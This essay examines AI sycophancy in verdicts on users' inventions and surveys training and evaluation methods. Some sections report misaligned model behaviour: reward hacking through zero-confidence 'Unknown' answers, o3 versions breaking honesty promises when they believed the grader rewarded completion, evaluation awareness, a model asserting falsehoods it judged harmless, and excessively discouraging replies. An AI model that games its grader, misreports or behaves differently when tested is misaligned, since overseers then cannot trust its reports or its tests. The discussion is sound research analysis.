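An evasive answer does almost as much damage as a flattering one, which may surprise a company that considers vagueness safe. The inventor learns nothing about the physics, the hedges get cut when the answer is quoted, and the invention still gets called "new" even though a school student had already proposed much the same thing.

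An earlier draft of the quotable answer said that "even a perfect device would add only about 40 minutes to ten hours". That is correct, but the inventor could have put just "a perfect device" on the page. Such phrases are easier to spot when reading for words that could be quoted out of context than when reading for accuracy.

Even the final version can be misquoted. An inventor could print "a 30% gain from waste heat" and leave out "is impossible". But quoting a fragment with no verb to reverse the sentence's meaning is much harder to pass off as an honest mistake than choosing a favourable sentence.

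### "Write me a testimonial"

A request for a testimonial is difficult because it could mean several things, and the assistant should respond according to who will be named as the testimonial's author.

If the inventor wants copy in the company's own voice, the assistant can write it with enthusiasm, because readers expect a seller to like the product. The facts still have to be right, so the copy can't promise 30%. If the words will appear under the assistant's name, they should match the verdict it would give anyone who asked neutrally. It can't say "I love using this clip," because it has never used one. The assistant should decline to write a quote for a customer who doesn't exist.

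Often the inventor won't have said whether they want advertising copy or an assessment. An example in OpenAI's new Spec, reported by 日本時事新聞, suggests how to handle this. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI counts both simply placing the order and flatly refusing as mistakes. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little. Similarly, if an inventor began the chat by asking for brutal honesty and now wants a glowing line, the assistant could ask a short question that most people will be able to answer: "Do you want advertising copy in your own name, or my assessment?"

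The inventor may still insist on the 30%. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own idea of what is good, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a strong argument against an assistant that refuses to advertise products it considers tacky. It is much weaker here, because whether a clip can add three hours to a battery isn't a moral question, and the people a mistake would hurt are customers who never gave the assistant any instructions.

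### When the invention is good

Honest wording can put good inventions at an unfair disadvantage. If one inventor publishes "a 20% chance of reaching the market" and a rival with a worse product publishes "revolutionary", many customers will choose the rival. Including the base rate helps a little, because it shows that 20% is nearly three times the usual figure, but a crowdfunding page is a bad place to explain base rates.

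For a good invention, the assistant may be able to quote a measured result, which is better than an adjective. Suppose the inventor gives up on waste heat and puts a small battery in the clip. An independent laboratory times 20 runs with the clip and 20 without, and finds that the clip adds three hours. After reading the laboratory's report, the assistant can write, "In an independent laboratory's timed runs, the clip added three hours of battery life," with a credit stating that it read the report and didn't test the clip. The assistant shouldn't weaken this strong quote to look careful. If the result is excellent for a clip of that size and price, it should say so and include the comparison.

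Praise that depends on evidence is also harder to get by asking again. Suppose that half of strong ideas and 2% of weak ones have a good laboratory report, and that the assistant gives its strongest praise only to those. (These figures are invented too.) A strong idea is then 25 times as likely as a weak one to get that praise, which raises the chance that a praised idea is strong from 9% to about 71%, far more than the best of ten ordinary raves did. Asking ten times makes no difference, because a new chat doesn't produce a new laboratory report. An inventor could look for a lenient laboratory, but that is much harder than asking the assistant again.

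In a case like this, the inventor would do better to quote the laboratory directly. The assistant can suggest that and explain the report in plain language, which is useful to a small inventor with no marketing budget.

Some inventors have a good idea but can't yet afford to test it. An honest assessment will give them only a modest quote, perhaps "The calculation supports the claim, but nobody has tested the device". This puts them at a disadvantage that no wording can fix, because a stranger can't tell them from someone with a bad idea who also can't afford a test.

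### When the inventor pushes back

Many inventors will argue with a negative verdict, and some will be right, so the assistant should recheck its calculation or search the first time an inventor objects. After that, it should change the verdict only for something that would also change a stranger's mind, such as a measurement, a document or a flaw in the reasoning.

An inventor's insistence alone is very weak evidence that an idea is strong. Suppose 60% of inventors with strong ideas argue back, and 50% of those with weak ones do. Then an objection raises the chance that the idea is strong from 9% to only about 11%. The real rates are unknown, but some of the Canadian inventors kept working after the programme told them to stop, which suggests that people with poor prospects can be very persistent.

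In a long argument, the model may also start to treat the 30% figure as established because it has read it so often. According to 日本時事新聞, the new Spec's rules on context require the model to keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. That rule could easily be extended to keep both separate from what anyone has measured. At the end of the chat, the model should still write "You report a 30% gain."

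If the assistant changes its verdict, it should give the reason in the same sentence, as in "With the laboratory's figures, the claim now looks sound." Otherwise the inventor can publish only the final answer, and readers will mistake a verdict given after repeated pressure for the assistant's first impression.

### A tool with orders to be upbeat

Suppose a company sells an "idea validator" built on one of OpenAI's models, with a hidden instruction to be upbeat and encouraging. The inventor describes the laptop device to it and gets a page of praise to show investors.

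Developers rank above users in OpenAI's hierarchy and can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. OpenAI gave them broad latitude in the October 2025 Spec, trusting that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition may correct a tool that annoys people, but it probably won't correct a validator that flatters them by approving every idea, and could easily favour it, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred affirming replies.

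"Be upbeat" is most naturally a request about tone, and the model can follow it without changing its conclusion. In the same experiments, a warm style by itself didn't significantly change people's judgement. So the tool could follow the developer's instruction and still give the inventor an assessment worth paying for by cheerfully saying, "Waste heat can't add 30%, but a clip with a battery in it might, and you've found this out before spending anything on tooling."

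An instruction to "tell every user that the idea is viable" fixes the verdict before anyone has described an invention. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it discusses and how it sounds, but they can't make it work against its users, and Claude's honesty rules still apply. Under OpenAI's hierarchy, the matter is more open to dispute because developers can override many of the defaults. OpenAI promises to explain the important rules behind the model's behaviour to ChatGPT users, but it only encourages outside developers to do the same for theirs.

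The model can be honest about the effect of a confidential instruction without revealing the instruction. It can list only strengths and label them: "These are the idea's strengths only. I haven't assessed whether it works." An inventor could still cut the label off when quoting the list, but would at least know not to spend the family savings because of it. The validator's owner might prefer a model that leaves the label out. But a company that sells verdicts with only one possible outcome is doing what the invention promoters did, and the model's maker has good reason to refuse to help.

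## Training a model to give accurate verdicts

A company can publish good rules for verdicts and still get a model that flatters users, because a model learns whatever its training rewards. Adding instructions afterwards doesn't help much. In the one model where researchers tried it, a warning about optimism in the prompt removed only about a third of the measured bias. The company therefore has to change what training rewards, which is hard because several scores that look sensible train a model to exaggerate, reject everything or say nothing useful.

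### Why squared error rewards honesty

Suppose a model must state the chance that the laptop clip reaches the market. Call the stated chance *p* and the true chance *q*. Once the outcome is known, training gives it a value *o*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and subtracts (*p* − *o*)² from the model's reward. Forecasters call this penalty the Brier score. Its average value is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

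The model can't change the last term, so the penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*. A model that doesn't know the true chance does best by reporting its best estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

A simpler penalty, the plain distance between *p* and *o*, is not proper. Suppose 7 of 100 inventions will succeed and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. If it predicts 7% every time, its total penalty is 7 × 0.93 + 93 × 0.07, or about 13. If it predicts 0% every time, the penalty is only 7. Training on this penalty would teach the model to give every invention no chance of success.

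Now suppose the reward also includes approval, because users like hearing higher numbers. If approval adds *a* × *p*, the part of the average reward that depends on the answer is

*a* × *p* − (*p* − *q*)²

Its slope is *a* − 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero when

*p* = *q* + *a*/2

With *q* = 7% and *a* = 0.4, the best answer is 27%. The model loses 0.04 in accuracy by exaggerating and gains 0.08 in approval. To keep the exaggeration below one percentage point, a developer would have to keep *a* below 0.02.

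Approval helps the weakest ideas most in relative terms. It raises a 50% chance of success to 70%, but nearly quadruples a 7% chance. The better idea was about seven times as likely to succeed as the weaker one, but now looks less than three times as likely. The ideas stay in the same order, so a test that checked only the model's ranking would not detect the problem.

Real training combines many scores and doesn't follow this formula exactly. But the derivation suggests why adding a thumbs-up signal to GPT-4o could have done harm even while other signals rewarded accuracy.

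It also suggests a remedy. Developers could ask people to compare only answers that give the same verdict, such as a warm one and a curt one. Both would have the same *p*, so people's approval could influence the tone without raising *p*. Nobody seems to have tested this on inventions.

### Confidence training and its loopholes

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions and state its confidence. Each answer earned one point if correct and zero if not, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. They trained the model on 20,000 trivia questions with supporting paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure.

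Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, left an average gap of 37 percentage points between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 3 points, while accuracy hardly changed (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On mathematics problems the gap fell from 26 points to 10.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 after training with the new reward. An assistant trained this way on quizzes might therefore still be badly calibrated about inventions.

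The point for a correct answer is essential. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model without it, on squared error alone, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Some models trained on rewards with this loophole ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

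Even with a reward for correct answers, a model may give up on hard questions if the confidence penalty is too large. Suppose the model has a chance *c* of being right and reports it honestly. If the reward and penalty have equal weight, its average score is *c* − *c*(1 − *c*), or *c*², which is never negative. If the penalty counts double, the average becomes *c*(2*c* − 1), which is negative when *c* is between 0 and one half. The model then does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy on the hardest trivia questions from about 20% to about 10%.

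For inventions, the equivalent of answering "Unknown" is making a safe claim that nobody asked about. If the assistant can choose what to predict, it can state with 99.9% confidence that the laptop clip won't outsell the iPhone. So the developer has to choose the claim before the model answers, such as "the clip adds at least 30% to battery life in a timed test".

A more technical mistake, rescaling scores during training, can turn an honest score into a harsh one. GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above average. It also rescales the scores to have the same spread for every question. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that this rescaling can make models overconfident about chance events.

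A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model gives each of 100 inventions a 7% chance of success, and seven succeed. Each success pushes the model's next estimate up in proportion to 0.93, and each failure pushes it down in proportion to 0.07. These pushes balance, because 7 × 0.93 = 93 × 0.07. If rescaling makes every push equally strong, the 93 failures outweigh the seven successes and the estimate drifts towards zero. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the rescaling, as Tan and colleagues did.

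### Learning from expert reviewers

Developers can also train a model to imitate experts. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this in *GUIDE*, using reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. They started with a small open model, which gave mostly general praise, as did other models they tried. They first trained it on 4,000 evaluations written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Then they had it write 16 evaluations of each of 1,000 research ideas and, for each idea, trained it on the evaluation that best matched the human reviewers' ratings and comments.

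The resulting model, GUIDE-7B, was less generous than the general-purpose models, but still more generous than people.

| Evaluator | Average rating out of 10 | Typical spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.44 |
| GUIDE-7B | 5.81 | 0.47 |
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.21 |

Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers also tested whether GUIDE-7B could identify papers that the conference would accept. It rated 1,000 papers, of which 319 were accepted. Of the 30% it rated highest, 51.3% were accepted, compared with 50.2% of the top 30% chosen by DeepSeek-R1, its teacher. That is a tiny gain, though GUIDE-7B is a much smaller model. In another version of the test, GUIDE-7B reached 52.3%, compared with 43.0% for the same model without the extra training.

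The training reward was also not a proper scoring rule. The program that turned evaluations into ratings got the highest expected reward by putting all its probability on the most likely rating. If reviewers were 40% likely to give an idea a 5, and less likely to give any other rating, the program did best by giving a 5 a probability of 100%. This would be a bad way to teach an assistant to state honest probabilities, though it may be harmless for ranking papers.

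Expert ratings are noisy. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which another conference sent some papers to two separate committees. The published figures imply that when one committee accepted a paper, the other agreed only about half the time. A model that imitated either committee perfectly would also learn the random part of its decisions.

### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

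Models' explanations of novelty are often better than their scores, which cluster near the middle of the scale. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa designed Think-Probe-Respond to get a better score from the same reasoning.

The model first reasons about an idea using descriptions of the five novelty levels, without seeing any numbers. At the end of the reasoning, a simple statistical program, the only part that needs training, uses the model's internal activity to predict which level human experts would choose. The researchers insert the description of that level into the model's answer, and the model continues from there with its justification.

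Schopf and colleagues tested this on nine open models. It beat the best competing approach by 22.3% on average, and the competitors included approaches that retrained the model. The program worked best when it read the activity at the end of the reasoning, and the signal usually weakened once the model began to write its answer.

The nine models still scored very low, between 20.0 and 25.2 on a measure that weights all five novelty levels equally and gives 100 for perfect predictions. Given how often experts chose each level, random guessing would score about 18.5. Most of the improvement may therefore come from using the whole scale. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that simply stated a score got 15.1 to 17.1, worse than random guessing on this measure, because they almost never chose the extremes correctly.

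The researchers describe the internal signal as the model's latent belief. They may be right, but the program only learned which patterns of activity go with experts' scores, and those patterns can be useful without being a belief. The method also makes the model justify a score it didn't choose, so if the program is wrong, the inventor gets a fluent argument for the wrong verdict.

### Turning down praise without turning down agreement

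Developers might instead try to remove flattery directly. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity with and without praise, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity while it wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed how often the model praised users by 39 percentage points on average, while neither false nor genuine agreement changed by more than 8 points. In a larger Qwen model, praise changed by 9 points and each kind of agreement by less than half a point.

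They could also increase false agreement while barely affecting genuine agreement. This matters for inventors with good ideas, because a crude attempt to make a model less agreeable could stop it from confirming true claims.

Because the two faults are independent, one correction won't fix both. An assistant that praises less might still accept the 30% figure, so a developer has to measure each behaviour separately.

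The experiments used arithmetic and simple facts, and the main ones increased praise because the models gave hardly any to begin with. The researchers also didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. Reducing praise this way could therefore make the assistant equally unenthusiastic about good and bad inventions, which would be no more informative than praising both.

### Learning from results

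When experimental results are available, they are better training data than opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of AI research ideas and the results of testing them. Its accuracy at picking the better idea in new pairs rose from about 51% to 77%. On 45 pairs in one field, a system built on the trained model got 64.4% right and a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished ideas, which the model couldn't have read about, the system scored 63.6%.

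Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. Their model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

In both studies, models that produced explanations were less accurate. Mule and colleagues' model was right 71.4% of the time when it also had to give its reasons, and Wen and colleagues' GPT-4.1 was right only 48% of the time after training on its own written reasoning. A verdict that may be quoted needs reasons, so a developer may have to choose between the most accurate model and one that can explain its verdicts.

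Comparisons have an advantage over single ratings because a model that praises everything, or rejects everything, can't pick the winner of a pair. But ranking the laptop clip above a heated mouse mat doesn't show whether either will work. The model would still need a base rate to turn a ranking into a probability.

Developers can also train models on the outcomes of world events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model trained on resolved events beat the leading reasoning models of the time on accuracy and calibration. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also found large improvements over models without such training. But outcomes are harder to collect for inventions, because most fail slowly and without any announcement, while many news events resolve within weeks or months and someone records the result.

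Among the methods in the table, only the patent searches involved real inventions, and they addressed novelty.

| Training or correction | Tried on |
|---|---|
| Confidence scored by squared error | Trivia and mathematics |
| Expert ratings (GUIDE) | Machine learning papers |
| Reading internal activity | Machine learning ideas |
| Altering praise and agreement | Arithmetic and simple facts |
| Experimental results | AI research ideas |
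| Resolved events | World events |
| Patent search records | Patent applications |

### Where the right answers could come from

Patent offices have the largest supply of expert decisions on inventions. Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, used 38,397 search reports from the Japan Patent Office, which record the searches and the documents they found. The researchers rewarded a model for each step that shortened the list of results while keeping a relevant document in it.

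Before this training, a typical relevant document sat in a list of 768. Afterwards, the typical list had about 50, short enough for a person to read. The trained model put 55% of the relevant documents in lists of under 100, compared with 28% for the human searchers, but it found 88% overall, compared with the humans' 97%. When the researchers rewarded the model for the whole search instead, it found 99%, in typical lists of about 130. For an inventor about to spend money, missing fewer documents is probably worth the extra reading.

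Good training examples matter as much as good scores. Wang and colleagues improved their small patent agent by training it on about 3,000 searches chosen for quality. When they trained the same model on 3,000 randomly chosen searches instead, it used no more of the examiners' documents than it had before training.

However, patent decisions take time. PatRe, an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, reports that US applicants waited an average of 20.5 months for a first response in 2025. Patent decisions also cover only inventions that somebody paid to patent. And an examiner who doesn't cite a document hasn't necessarily judged it irrelevant, so training can wrongly penalise a model for finding something the examiner missed.

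Repeated physical tests would give the best answers about feasibility. A developer could pay a laboratory to test a few hundred devices and get results within weeks or months. The developer would have to choose the devices before knowing the results, because inventors are more likely to publish successes than failures. Even careful records contain mistakes. Annotators who checked Wen and colleagues' experimental results found errors in 11% of the labels in the first round and 2.5% in the last, often because a label treated a high score as good when a low one was better. For claims that don't need a laboratory, a developer could generate thousands of designs that would break a known physical limit, and as many that wouldn't, and know the right answers immediately.

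Commercial outcomes are the slowest and least complete source of training data. *Rule Forest* (2025), a study of startup founders, waits eight years before counting a company as a failure. A model trained on such records learns about markets that may no longer exist. Kumar and colleagues use the same $500 million threshold for success as *VCBench*, and count a company as a failure if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million. Neither group includes a company that raised $50 million and sold for $100 million, or an inventor who never raised any money.

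When the outcomes are old, a model may also remember who succeeded, as *VCBench* suspected. *LLM-AR* (2025) therefore removes founders' identities and anything that happened after they started their companies. What remains may not be very informative. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) found that most founders who succeed look almost identical on paper to those who fail. Adding a language model's reading of their written profiles did not improve the predictions, because the profiles only restated the same career data. Similarly, a longer description of an invention adds no evidence if an assistant has only expanded the same few facts.

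An AI company could ask its users what became of their inventions, but the replies would be biased. Suppose 7% of inventions succeed, half of the successful inventors reply, and only 10% of the unsuccessful ones do. Out of 1,000 inventors, 35 successful and 93 unsuccessful ones would reply, so successes would make up 27% of the replies. A model trained on those replies, even with a proper scoring rule, would learn to predict a 27% chance of success, the same exaggeration that approval produced earlier.

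The verdicts can also distort the data on which inventions sell. If the assistant persuades an inventor to give up, nobody finds out whether the invention would have sold. A model could therefore be too harsh about a certain kind of device for years without a counterexample appearing. To detect the error, the developer would need outcomes for inventions that the model hadn't judged.

### Harsh, middling or vague

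Training against flattery can simply produce a harsher style. A model's severity may have little to do with the work it is judging. GPT-4o-mini gave the highest average rating in the GUIDE study, but when Liu and colleagues used it in another reviewing system, AI Scientist, it tended to reject every paper. In that system, GPT-4.1-nano accepted 17% of papers and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 85%, compared with the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 32%.

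Even a proper score gives only weak protection against blanket rejection when success is rare. If seven of 100 inventions succeed, saying 7% every time gives a total squared error of 6.51, and saying 0% every time gives 7.00. The model therefore gains less than half a point by giving the accurate rate instead of rejecting everything. Saying 27% every time gives 10.51, so training would penalize this flattery much more than blanket rejection. Comparisons between successful and unsuccessful inventions can help to correct this, since a model that rejects everything doesn't identify which invention succeeded.

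Ratings can also stay bunched near the middle after training. GUIDE-7B's ratings were lower than DeepSeek-R1's, but almost as tightly bunched. If training scores a single rating by squared error, a model that is unsure should choose something near the average, so the bunching is partly a correct response to the reward. A developer can instead ask the model for a probability for each rating, because an inventor learns much more from "probably a 2, but possibly a 5" than from "3".

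Well-calibrated answers can also be useless. If 7% of inventions succeed, an assistant that gives every invention a 7% chance is perfectly calibrated, but inventors learn nothing about their own devices. Suppose the model could instead pick out 20 inventions in every 100 with a 30% chance each and give the other 80 about 1%. A developer who tracked only calibration would see no improvement, but squared error would reward the change, with the expected total penalty falling from 6.51 to about 5.2.

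### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to work out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

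The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader.

This result came from coding tasks and an older model, so it may not carry over to verdicts on inventions. If it does, replacing a grader who rewards praise with one who rewards accuracy might not teach the model to aim for accuracy. The model might instead learn that this grader prefers sober verdicts, give them whenever a conversation looks like a test, and go back to flattery when the user is a hopeful inventor who can click a thumbs-up button.

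More training of the same kind may not remove the habit. An honest model and one that is trying to please an accurate grader give the same answers during training, so they earn the same reward. Scoring the model's verdicts against outcomes that nobody knows yet, such as the result of a future battery test, should help because there are no grader's preferences to guess. The model could still exploit a flaw in the scoring formula, as the one that answered "Unknown" did.

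A developer could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to look for the problem. The developer would use training documents to teach one copy of the assistant that its graders favour encouragement, and another that they favour severity. Both would then judge the laptop clip. The waste heat is the same in either case, so if the copies disagree about the 30%, at least one is basing its verdict on what it believes its graders favour.

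## Testing whether verdicts are accurate and survive quotation

A developer who has trained a model to give accurate verdicts still needs to test whether the training worked. Most existing tests measure flattery in private conversations about facts, morals or personal problems. They can show that a model gives in to users, but nobody seems to have tested whether a stranger who reads only one sentence of a verdict learns what the model concluded.

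### Flattery or a reasonable update?

An inventor who believes in a device may know something about it, so the inventor's opinion is a small piece of evidence. A model that changes its answer after hearing that opinion may be updating reasonably rather than flattering the inventor. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *BASIL*.

The researchers asked models for the probability of an outcome, using three versions of each question. One version mentioned nobody's opinion, one said that a named person believed the outcome would happen, and one said "I believe" it would. A model that changes its estimate as much for the named person as for the user is responding to opinions in general, so the researchers count only the extra change for the user as sycophancy. The outcomes included how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given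 country would find some behaviour acceptable.

The table applies each model's average shift to a claim that it would otherwise have rated 50% likely.

| Model | Someone else believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

Without the comparison in which a named person held the opinion instead of the user, GPT-4o-mini's whole ten-point rise would have looked like flattery, but eight of those points also appeared when the opinion was the other person's. Llama shifted 26 points when the opinion was the user's and barely changed when it was the other person's.

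The comparison isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint at what the user thinks. An inventor who has timed the battery also knows more than a bystander, so trusting the inventor more could be reasonable. A test on inventions therefore has to supply the same facts in every version.

*BASIL* also checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives the laptop clip a 7% chance of reaching the market. Asked separately, it says that 60% of products that reach the market would first get 500 paid pre-orders, compared with 5% of products that don't. After hearing that the clip has 500 pre-orders, it should give a chance of

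(0.07 × 0.60) / (0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.05) ≈ 47%

If the assistant gives 70% once the inventor sounds hopeful, it contradicts its earlier answers. Testers can see this without knowing what happened to the clip, which is useful when outcomes take years.

But flattery can also make a model look more consistent. Atwell and colleagues found that a user's opinion tended to increase the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and to reduce it when the model had underreacted. For example, a model that underreacted and said 30% when it should have said 47% might move to 47% only because the user seemed keen.

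They also trained the small Llama model on 600 of its own most consistent answers. Its extra shift towards users' opinions, compared with other people's, fell by about 90%. However, the model now shifted much further towards other people's opinions, so its total shift towards the user's view fell by only a third. A developer who published only the 90% figure would make the problem look nearly solved.

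### Asking people

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found five main methods: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false statement, and having another model judge the answers. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic, though one had crowdworkers rate overall performance.

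Tests for sycophancy can measure something else. A model that abandons a correct answer after "Are you sure?" may be unreliable, and one that adapts to a persona may be personalising its answer. Batzner and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't ask people whether they find the answers sycophantic should use a narrower name, such as "agreeableness bias".

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, did ask people. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers reduced 30 statements to eight, which fall into three groups:

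- Uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions.
- Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- Excitement about the conversation.

In two of the studies, some chatbots had instructions to flatter the user and others to challenge the user. On the five-point scale, people rated the flattering ones 1.4 points higher in one study and 1.0 higher in the other. When three language models gave ratings using the same eight statements, the gap was 2.0 to 2.4 points. People and models disagreed most about excitement, where the gap was only 0.4 points in people's ratings and about 2 in the models'. Part of the disagreement may arise because the models rated all 838 conversations and people read a small selection. But it also looks as if a model that detects flattery gives higher ratings on everything else as well.

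People trusted a chatbot less when it seemed eager to please and more when it seemed excited. Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. So a developer who monitors trust could miss a chatbot accepting the 30% figure without question, which is the behaviour that matters most to an inventor.

The scale also doesn't measure whether the user deserved the support. An assistant that correctly tells an inventor that a good device works would score higher for "supported A's viewpoint". SyPr's comparison with warranted praise avoids this problem, but only where somebody can judge how good the work is.

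People can miss flattery when they judge a model's answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic models "objective". Human judges are more useful for testing what a stranger would conclude from a quoted sentence, because that test measures readers' impressions.

### What the developers report

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Inventors should worry about this trade-off, which a flattery score alone would not have shown.

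Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists sections on misleading users and on character traits in its contents, but none on judging users' inventions. It reports that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did, when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. This matters for the "idea validator" with hidden orders to be upbeat. It is worth testing whether a model would consider false praise for a laptop clip harmless.

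The closest published result on new ideas comes from a test of biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Expert teams were using the model to work on a scientific problem, not to judge a gadget. The finding may still be relevant to gadgets, because a clip-on version of a known laptop generator is also a minor variation on existing work.

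The safety results OpenAI highlights for GPT-6 Astra include better handling of harmful requests and of users under 18, which are different problems from flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It is unclear how Google's newest models compare on flattery. None of the three companies seems to have published a test that covers feedback on inventions.

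A model may also behave differently in tests than it does with users. Anthropic had an investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural tests, and another model scored the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to suggest that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how far to adjust the results.

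### Correcting a judge that makes mistakes

Checking thousands of verdicts by hand is expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. The judge passes some bad verdicts and fails some good ones, and these errors don't usually cancel out.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of flattering verdicts (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 30% of fair ones (its false-alarm rate). It reads 1,000 verdicts and flags 400 of them, or 40%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

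true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 17%. In 1,000 verdicts, 167 flattering ones would produce 150 correct flags and 833 fair ones would produce 250 false alarms, for a total of 400 flags, which matches the uncorrected rate of 40%. That uncorrected rate is more than twice the true one. With this judge, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

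The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from verdicts that people have also labelled. With 100 verdicts labelled flattering and 100 labelled fair, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 29% for the true rate of flattery. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so it would help to have people label more fair verdicts, while having the judge read another 10,000 verdicts would hardly help. The formula also treats people's labels as correct, but the two teachers who checked SyPr agreed only moderately about where excessive praise begins.

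Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model can give misleading results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose a second model flatters in 30% of its verdicts but does it more subtly, so the judge catches only 60% of the flattering ones. The judge then flags 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 39%, of the model's verdicts. Correcting this with the first model's error rates gives 15%, so the second model looks slightly better than the first although it flatters nearly twice as often. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, sharing error rates in this way produced a confident conclusion that favoured the wrong model.

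Fiedler recommends checking the gap between the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate for each model separately. The gap is 0.6 in the first example and 0.3 in the second. When one judge marked two models' biology answers, the gap was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. A judge with a gap of 0.09 can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and no formula can fix that.

Judges can also favour an answer because of its position or length, or because a related model wrote it. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a program that adjusts a judge's confidence to correct many such biases at once, and reports that it also improves accuracy. But the program learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and people tend to prefer flattery. To use it for judging verdicts on inventions, a developer would have to replace those choices with expert labels of which verdict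 was more accurate.

### A test for verdicts on inventions

Several established methods could form part of a test for this task. The table below combines them into a proposed test that nobody seems to have run.

| Part | Already tried | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | User, stranger and neutral versions of a question | Inventions belonging to the user, a friend or a rival |
| Back-testing | Hiding later information about startups and patents | Inventions whose outcomes came after the model's training data |
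| Repeated tries | Asking a model the same thing several times | Scoring the most favourable of ten verdicts |
| Excerpts | Having people rate whole conversations | Having strangers infer the verdict from its most flattering sentence |
| Unfair dismissal | Mixing possible and impossible engineering designs | Strong inventions with measured results |

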